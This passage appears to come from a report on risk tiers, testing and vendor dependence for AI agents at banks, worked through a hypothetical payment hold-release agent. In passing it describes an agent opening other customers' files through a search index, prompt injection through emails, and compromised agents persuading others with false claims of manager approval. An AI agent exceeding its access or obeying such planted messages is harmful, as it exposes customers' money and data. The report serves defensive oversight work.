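| The agent can open only the current customer's file | Two of 200 attempts to open other files succeeded through a search index. Engineers closed the route, and all 200 attempts failed on 24 November. |
| Analysts review payments from $50 to $499.99 | They caught 171 of 180 planted frauds |
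| A circuit breaker stops the agent at 40 releases in ten minutes | It worked in a simulated surge on 19 November |
| Trained staff can take over if the agent stops | Not yet proven: two of six could not log in on 25 November |

The specimen keeps the unsuccessful tests because later readers learn more from them than from a row of ticks. An entry that said only "human review: yes" would omit that analysts missed 5% of the planted frauds. With 180 cases, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. The committee can accept that for payments under $500, but because of it, no one should cite this record to justify similar reviews of corporate wires.

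If the agent later causes a loss, the recorded dissent lets an investigator see which argument was wrong. It also protects the head of card payments if the stricter controls turn out to be unnecessary.

This record gives the bank's reasons for allowing the agent to act, and the action log shows what the agent did. The National Law Review also advises banks to keep evidence of inputs, sources, overrides and system changes. If each log entry includes the version numbers in the record, an auditor can match a wrong release to the limits that applied that day. The FSB suggests keeping old versions of prompts so that a bank can return to an earlier configuration.

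Steptoe advises banks to consider whether their documents show how they approve, test, monitor and control consequential uses of AI. Half a page of documentation could be enough for a Tier 4 drafting tool. UBS argues in its *Response to Consultation* that internal productivity tools should not need the same documentation and senior attention as uses that affect customers.

### What banks have disclosed

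The FSB took comments on its report until 22 July 2026, and more than 100 organisations and individuals have published responses. The FSB (2026) lists Crédit Agricole, JPMorgan Chase, KeyBank, Nedbank, UBS and United Overseas Bank among them. The FSB said it expected to publish a final report in the coming months, so a bank should check for one before relying on the consultation text.

JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation* describes a framework the bank is "building today" for more advanced future agents. It separates the human owner's accountability for a system from oversight, which is how people and software monitor the system and intervene. It also recommends "delegated-lineage" records, which show who authorised an important action, within what scope, and how that authority passed from one agent to another. If the hold-release agent called a second agent to check a merchant, the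 record would show whether the second agent had acquired any power to release money.

JPMorgan Chase suggests examining patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override for signs that reviewers are rubber-stamping. This is practical, but the bank publishes no results from doing it. It presents most of its practices as things firms "should consider", and none of them defines a scale of tiers or specifies who approves a tier. The response is good evidence of how a large bank thinks about governing agents, but readers can learn little from it about what happens when one of the bank's business units proposes an agent.

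UBS reports more than 560 live AI uses and about 900 in development. A central AI office, with staff from technology, operations and risk, sets standards, while each business division has its own head of AI. On 1 April, UBS changed its policy to manage risk by AI system instead of by individual use, which it says reduces duplication.

The change is partly due to workload, since spending two days reviewing each of the 900 uses in development would occupy about eight people for a year. UBS also questions whether risk tiers should apply to individual uses, as the OCC's tiers and the FSB's risk assessments do. But a single rating for the hold-release agent would be misleading if the bank also used the agent for corporate wires. A bank could record the shared facts about a system once, such as its model and security tests, and still set a tier for each use.

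UBS argues more persuasively that a single rating of inherent risk cannot determine how deeply the risk function should review a system. The hold-release agent, for example, needs a thorough review of its payment controls but may need only a brief review of its supplier if the bank already knows that supplier well. UBS accepts that an overall rating helps to sort cases and oversee them as a whole. It does not publish how many uses fall into each tier or how often its risk function changes a proposed rating.

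The FSB says its case studies draw on actual practice, but those on inventories do not name the banks or report how complete the inventories are. Two other respondents doubt that documents alone prove much. Certavixx Technologies argues that governance that looks sound on paper can fail in operation, and that supervisors cannot readily test whether a stated control worked at the time of a decision. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* describes a gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. Certavixx proposes a standard evidence record and EthicAI sells independent assurance, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. A bank could still address their doubts with fairly simple figures, such as the share of live agents with a complete record or the number of controls that failed when auditors retested them.

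### The pull towards a lower-risk tier

A lower-risk tier usually means a quicker approval and fewer controls to pay for. The FSB reports that some large banks set targets for AI adoption, including measures of productivity and cost, which add to the pressure on a manager whose launch is late. The risk function has a similar but weaker incentive, because every system it moves out of the upper tiers reduces its workload. Managers and the risk function are supposed to check each other, but both may therefore prefer a lower tier.

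This can happen without anyone lying. The owner might count an analyst who approves everything as full human oversight, or describe customer files as "internal data". They might also split one agent into a harmless-looking research tool and a simple program that releases payments on its advice. Each part could look safer than the whole, which is a good reason to require the inventory to show what each system's output triggers.

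The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a similar problem in credit ratings before the financial crisis. For a time, the market and regulators treated all AAA-rated paper as low risk, whether it was corporate debt or a slice of a complex mortgage product. The comparison is useful because classification errors spread. Once the bank puts a payment agent in the wrong tier, other units may cite that decision as a precedent for their own agents.

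Having a second assessor independently review a random sample of systems can show whether the bank is placing systems in too low a tier. Suppose 30 of the 600 systems in the lower-risk tiers belong in a higher one. A random sample of 60 would contain three of them on average, with only about a 4% chance of containing none. About 27 would remain undiscovered, so the bank should also check every system that can move money or change customer records. The second assessor should choose a tier before seeing the original one, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

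The bank can also compare similar systems. A search of the inventory for agents with permission to release payments might find five in Tier 1 and one in Tier 2. The difference may be justified, for example by a much lower limit, but the owner of the Tier 2 agent should have to explain it. The search should use the permissions in the live systems, since an owner who understates the risk may also describe the agent's job too narrowly. Comparison will not reveal a mistake that all six owners made.

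Every downgrade should have written reasons that state what changed and give the evidence for it. The FSB accepts that reassessment can lower a rating, for instance as a bank comes to understand a complex technology better. Removing an agent's power to release payments is a strong reason for a downgrade. Six months without an incident is a weak reason, because an agent that has a serious failure once every 500 days on average still has about a 70% chance of going 180 days without one.

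These checks should also cover overstated tiers. If assessors protect themselves by putting every system in Tier 1, the committee will have less time for the few that could cause a serious loss.

The evidence reviewed here does not measure how often assessors agree on a bank's tiers or how often banks understate them, although such studies may exist. The small volunteer exercise described earlier, in which people sorted security risks to agents, did not test tiers, and its participants had no stake in getting a system launched. A bank can use its own files to compare the tier each owner proposed with the one the risk function chose independently. If they disagreed about 20 systems and the owner proposed the lower-risk tier for 18, carelessness would be an unlikely explanation, because if errors were equally likely in either direction, owners would propose the lower tier in 18 or more of the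 20 cases only about once in 5,000 times. High agreement would be less informative, since an owner and a reviewer who both want a quick approval can agree on the wrong tier.

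## Reclassifying systems when the underlying model changes

A system's tier can be wrong a month after a bank approves it, even if nobody at the bank has changed the system. The supplier may have replaced the base model, or new tests may have shown that the model can do more than anyone thought. The specimen record for the hold-release agent therefore lists events that reopen its tier, which means checking whether the reasons for it still hold. Often they will, and the check may take only a few minutes.

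### Events that reopen a tier

| Event | What it changes in the assessment | Example at the hypothetical bank |
|---|---|---|
| New base-model version | Error rates, resistance to hostile instructions, and what the system could do if a restriction failed | The hold-release agent moves from Larch 4.2 to Larch 4.3 |
| New tool or permission | Permitted actions, reach and reversibility | The agent gains a tool for sending messages |
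| Move from internal to customer-facing use | Who suffers from an error, who might catch it, and who can send the system hostile text | The payment-summary tool starts explaining holds to cardholders |
| Incident | The evidence behind the existing ratings | The bank recovers much less of a loss than it had assumed |
| Developer's announcement that a model has reached a threshold | What the system might do beyond its permissions | Larch's developer raises its cyber rating from high to critical |

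Nagaraj and Lee treat a new version of the base model as a reason to validate a system again, because one update can change the chance of a harmful action, its reach and the share of the loss that can be recovered. They say the same of a new prompt or tool. The way information is presented can also matter. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language-model agents traded on coloured signals. When the experimenters made red mean good news and green mean bad news, and restated the unchanged probabilities in full, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors. A bank that changes only the layout of its fraud alerts should therefore rerun some tests, though a full review would be excessive.

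A new tool can raise a system's risk even if the model stays the same. Steptoe notes that changes in an agent's authority, its access to customer information or its ability to execute transactions may materially alter its risk profile. A fraudster who deceived the hold-release agent could already get a payment released. Once the agent can send messages, the fraudster might also get a customer's file. The messaging tool would look fairly harmless on its own, so the bank has to assess it together with the agent's existing permissions.

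Moving the payment-summary tool to customer-facing use removes a check that the old assessment relied on. Analysts used to correct the tool's mistakes, but cardholders have no transaction records to check its explanations against. Cardholders can also type instructions to the tool, which few analysts had any reason to do. In the OCC's illustrative scheme, the tool might move from Tier 3 (moderate) to Tier 2 (high) even if its output stayed the same.

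A bank can use an incident to improve its loss estimates. Suppose it expected to recover 20% of wrongly released money but recovers only 5%. It then loses 95 cents of each dollar instead of 80, an increase of about a fifth. If the incident shows that an error can spread to 400 payments rather than the assumed 40, the loss is ten times as large. The bank also needs to check other systems that rely on the failed control. If the incident happened at another company, it needs to check its own systems built on the same model.

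A threshold announcement is different because the system may not have changed, and the bank may only have learned more about it. Under the rule that capability can raise a tier but never lower it, the announcement matters most for agents that run code. It can also matter to a bank that does not use the model, since attackers may use it. Nagaraj and Lee treat a new class of attack as a signal to revise the assumed threats and redo the calculation.

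### Review by calendar and by event

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead among frontier models changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times between a bank's annual reviews, which is a strong argument against relying on those reviews alone.

The number of lead changes is a better guide to the pace of the field than to the risk at any one bank. A rival's new model does not change the hold-release agent if the agent stays on Larch 4.2. Conversely, the lead does not change when the leading developer replaces its own best model, or when a supplier adjusts a cheaper model that a bank uses. A bank that reviewed every system's tier after each change of lead would do much unnecessary work and still miss many of the updates that affected it.

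Event-based review is quicker. Under an annual calendar, a change made at a random time waits six months on average for review. But event-based review works only if somebody reports the event, and it can miss a series of small changes. If the bank reviews only increases of more than 10%, a manager could raise a $40,000 daily cap by 10% five times, to about $64,400, without a review. A calendar review that compares the live system with the last approved record would find the difference.

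The two methods therefore work best together, although the workload can be heavy. Suppose twenty systems use one model, the supplier updates it four times a year, and a full review of each system takes five working days. Reviewing every system after every update would take 400 days a year, compared with 100 for a single annual review. If the bank instead spent ten days testing each new version of the model, and then two days testing each system on its own job, the total would fall to 200. This would save work only if the common tests covered what the systems share, such as resistance to hostile instructions.

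### Changes the bank does not hear about

Vendors can change a system without telling the bank. According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework identifies vendor systems whose capabilities change without adequate visibility as a risk that conventional technology controls may miss.

Sometimes the bank does not know that it has an AI system. National Law Review notes that a vendor may add AI functions to an existing product without the bank appreciating the change in risk. The hypothetical bank might have bought its document store eight years ago as ordinary software. The vendor later adds a "summarise" button, and staff start using it on customer files. The AI inventory has no entry for the document store, so there is no tier to review. The bank could catch this by reading suppliers' release notes and checking its network logs for new connections to AI providers. The logs will not show these connections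 if the vendor makes them from its own computers.

Many vendors also build their products on another company's model. That company is a fourth party to the bank, which has no contract with it and may not know it is involved. Greenberg Traurig reports that the bank is still accountable if the embedded AI malfunctions, leaks data or harms customers. The bank also gets less notice of model changes than the vendor does. If the developer gives the vendor 30 days' notice and the vendor takes three weeks to tell the bank, the bank has nine days left to test the new version.

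The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list proposed guidance on third-party risk management, dated 11 September, with a request for comment. A bank should check whether a final text has replaced the proposal before it rewrites its supplier contracts. Suppliers are also under pressure to make changes more often. OSFI warns that providers may struggle to maintain their services while they repair a continuous stream of vulnerabilities, and suggests that institutions streamline their change management and testing to keep up. Requiring 90 days' notice of every change would delay some urgent security repairs.

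### Fixed versions and notice

A bank can ask its supplier for a fixed version, a dated copy of the model that stays the same until the bank chooses to switch, so that its test results remain valid for longer. However, the supplier can still change the systems around the model, such as the rules Anthropic uses to reroute some Opus 5.5 requests to Opus 4.8. An old version can also be less safe than a newer one. For example, a bank that stayed on GPT-5.6 Sol to avoid retesting would keep Sol's weaker resistance to hostile instructions.

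Vendors eventually retire fixed model versions. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. A bank whose staff used GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT accounts therefore had 15 days to test a replacement. The announcement made no immediate change for developers whose software called the model directly, so a bank that had built its own system on it did not yet have a deadline. This is a good reason for a bank to record how it reaches a model as well as which version it uses.

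Two weeks' notice is very little for a system in a high-risk tier, and even 30 days can be tight. At the hypothetical bank, the executive risk committee meets once a month, so the notice period might end before it saw any test results. The committee could approve the conditions for a replacement in advance, such as no forbidden actions in testing and no rise in wrong releases. If the new version failed a condition, the agent would stop and the fallback process would take over until the committee met.

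Contracts often promise notice of "material" changes, and the supplier usually decides what is material. A developer might consider a slightly more cautious model a minor improvement, even if it makes the bank's agent send twice as many cases to analysts. A clearer clause would require notice of every change to the version, prompts or safeguards, with a shorter notice period for emergency repairs. Mayer Brown advises putting any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, and a vendor cannot notify the bank of changes that the developer has not disclosed.

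### Regression tests, suspension and exit

A regression test runs the same cases through the old and new versions to find anything that has become worse. Suppose the bank runs 2,000 stored cases through Larch 4.2 and Larch 4.3, and each version gets 40 wrong, an error rate of 2%. If only ten of those errors are the same, the new version has introduced 30 errors, and they might all concern payments to foreign hotels. The bank has to compare the cases one by one, because the totals would show no change. It should also run each case several times, since the same input can produce different outputs.

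Regression tests are much weaker at detecting rare failures. If Larch 4.3 takes no forbidden action in 2,000 independent cases, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.15%. At 1,600 cases a day, that could still mean two or three forbidden actions daily. Stored cases also become outdated as fraudsters change their methods. A failed regression test is therefore a good reason to reject an update, but a pass is not enough to justify relaxing the preventive controls.

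The bank can also use a regression test to look for unannounced changes. It could send the same 100 cases to the model every night and investigate whenever the answers shift by more than their usual variation. This would probably reveal a replaced model, but it could easily miss a change that affected only unusual requests.

A right to suspend lets the bank stop using a product without breaching its contract. The OCC encourages banks to consider contract rights to monitor, test, restrict and terminate, according to National Law Review. A right to suspend is of limited use if the bank has no technical way to exercise it. If the bank cannot switch off the document store's AI summaries separately, it must either keep them on or shut staff out of their documents. Steptoe also suggests agreeing in advance who bears AI-related losses, which may help the bank recover money but will not restore a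 customer's privacy.

An exit plan sets out how the bank would move to another supplier or do without one. Prompts and tool descriptions written for one model may work badly with another, and the replacement is a new base model, so the bank has to reassess the system's tier. The bank should test the replacement before a switch is needed. The plan may also assume capacity that will not exist in a crisis. If a widely used model fails, many other customers will try to move to the same few alternatives on the same day.

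### Twenty systems and one model

A tier describes one system in one use, so a bank can classify every system correctly and still miss the risk that many of them fail together. Suppose a bank has twenty AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, and each failure costs $1 million.

If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more systems fail in the same year is below one in a hundred billion. But if half of each system's risk comes from a fault in a model that all twenty share, the chance that all twenty fail together is 1% each year.

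| | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure for each system | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of failures a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 33% | 19% |
| Chance that ten or more fail in a year | About 1.6 in a trillion | 1% |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $2.8 million | $20 million |

The systems with the shared fault would look safer in most years, because their failures happen together and more years have none. The bank also has about a 90% chance of going ten years without the shared fault appearing, so a clean record is weak evidence that the fault does not exist. If a $1 million loss is tolerable, each system could reasonably be in Tier 3, but a combined loss of $20 million might not be tolerable.

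The example is deliberately extreme, since a real fault would probably affect some systems more than others. For instance, a hidden instruction in an email cannot reach a system that never reads emails. The bank can estimate how much failures would overlap by identifying which of its systems would fail under a particular fault, such as a bad update or a phrase that reliably defeats the model's safeguards.

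The inventory can show which systems share a dependency if each entry names the base model, including the one inside a vendor's product. Products from three vendors may all depend on the same developer. The board could then see how many systems use each model and what the bank would lose if all of them failed on one day. The bank could also stagger its updates, moving two low-risk systems to a new version two weeks before the rest. That would catch faults that appear quickly, but it would not help with an old fault that an attacker has just discovered.

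If one agent reviews another's work and both use the same model, they may make the same mistake, so the bank should not count the reviewer as an independent control.

### Common exposure and contagion

Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically why adding more agents does not dilute a shared fault. They assume that each agent suffers some harm of its own, independent of the others, and that a fault in the shared model occasionally adds harm to all of them. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in the worst cases approaches

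*M* × *p* / (1 − τ) + μ

Here *M* is the harm the shared fault causes to an average agent, *p* is the probability of the fault, μ is the average harm from unrelated causes, and 1 − τ is the share of cases counted as the worst. The formula holds when *p* is no larger than that share. In the paper's example, *M* is 1, *p* is 3%, μ is 0.15 and 1 − τ is 5%. The formula gives 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18 over all cases. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared fault, the harm in the worst cases would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

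They conclude that a bank should give itself no credit for diversification among agents that share a base model. The conclusion follows from their assumptions, but the size of the effect depends on *p* and *M*, which nobody has measured for banks.

For irreversible harm, Nagaraj and Lee find that the worst-case average depends on the share of agents exposed to the fault multiplied by the share of the added risk that preventive controls leave in place. In their example, halving either share lowers the average from 0.304 to 0.157 of the harm from a single catastrophe. More detection does not lower it, because they again assume that detection comes after the action.

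Their second result concerns contagion, in which one compromised agent compromises others through shared tools or passwords. Let *c* be the average number of agents to which each one is linked, and *q* the chance that a compromise passes along a link. The product *cq* is roughly the number of further agents that each compromised agent infects. If it is below 1, an outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. If it is above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share *S* of all the agents, where

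*S* = 1 − e^(−*cqS*)

Suppose each agent has four links. If a compromise has a 20% chance of passing along each link, *cq* (the number of links times that chance) is 0.8 and outbreaks stay small. At 50%, *cq* is 2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the agents. Splitting the agents into four isolated groups limits the outbreak to about 20% of all agents, and splitting them into 16 limits it to about 5%.

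These results assume a very large number of agents, random links between them, and an outbreak that starts in one place. The formula is only a rough guide for a bank with twenty systems, because that number is small and several of the systems may connect to the same payment database. Splitting the systems into groups also no longer limits the spread if an attacker can start an outbreak in every group at once.

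Agents can also spread harm by talking to each other. A compromised agent might tell the hold-release agent that a manager has approved a payment, and the hold-release agent might then use its own legitimate permissions to release the money. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to the technical one. If the technical links contribute 0.8 and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the agents, even though the technical links looked safe on their own. This assumes that a persuaded agent spreads the compromise by both routes. If it can pass on only the false message, the larger figure, 0.8, determines whether the outbreak grows, and the outbreak stays small.

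Network segmentation does not stop a false message that travels through an approved channel. The bank can restrict which agents may message each other and make sure that a message from one agent never carries a manager's authority. The hold-release agent's purpose statement already does some of this by forbidding other agents to invoke that agent.

### Reliance on OpenAI and the cost of several suppliers

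Many financial institutions already depend on the same few developers. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports on a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance of 350 financial institutions and fintech companies, more than 140 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and financial authorities. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 69% of all respondents and 76% of those in the industry relied on OpenAI. Slightly more than half of the organisations used Google's models, and somewhat over a third used Anthropic's.

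These percentages add up to more than 150%, so many respondents must have used more than one developer. The figures count organisations, not systems or money, so a bank that uses OpenAI to draft emails counts the same as one that uses it to release payments. The survey also ended before Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra appeared, so the shares may have changed. Supervisors may find it hard to track the shares, since only 24% of the authorities surveyed collected data on the industry's adoption of AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years.

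Using a second supplier reduces the largest losses but makes smaller ones more frequent. If the bank in the earlier example divides its twenty systems equally between two models, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a shared fault, the chance that all twenty fail together falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The average loss in the worst 1% of years falls from $20 million to about $10 million. But the chance that at least ten systems fail rises from 1% to about 2%, because either model can now cause such a failure. The split is worthwhile if the bank can survive ten failures but not twenty. If ten failures would stop the bank's payments, the split roughly doubles the chance of that happening.

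The bank could instead keep a second model ready for every system. This would protect it if a supplier had an outage or withdrew its model, but the bank would have to test forty combinations of system and model instead of twenty. A second model would help less if an agent was making bad decisions, because someone would have to notice them before switching. A second supplier also means another contract, another company with access to the bank's data and more updates, and its model may be worse at the job. If ten of the twenty systems move to a model that raises their yearly chance of failure from 2% to 3%, the average number of failures a year across all twenty rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

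Two suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Their models could run in the same cloud or be vulnerable to the same deception. Nagaraj and Lee note that a technical attack written for one system often fails against another. They see no reason to expect the same of a persuasive false message, which an attacker writes for the task rather than the model.

They also show that agents built on entirely different models can still fail together if they copy each other more under stress. Nobody has yet tested whether stress has this effect, so it remains a conjecture. Reassuringly, agents without special instructions in Hansen and Lee's experiment followed their own information in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for human professionals. But the agents began to follow the crowd where doing so was profitable when the experimenters told them to maximise profit.

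A sensible compromise for most banks would be to keep a second supplier ready only for the few services that cannot stop, and to use one well-tested model for the rest. Some services may not need a second model. For example, the program that takes over from the hold-release agent uses fixed rules and text messages to customers, so a fault in a language model would not affect it.
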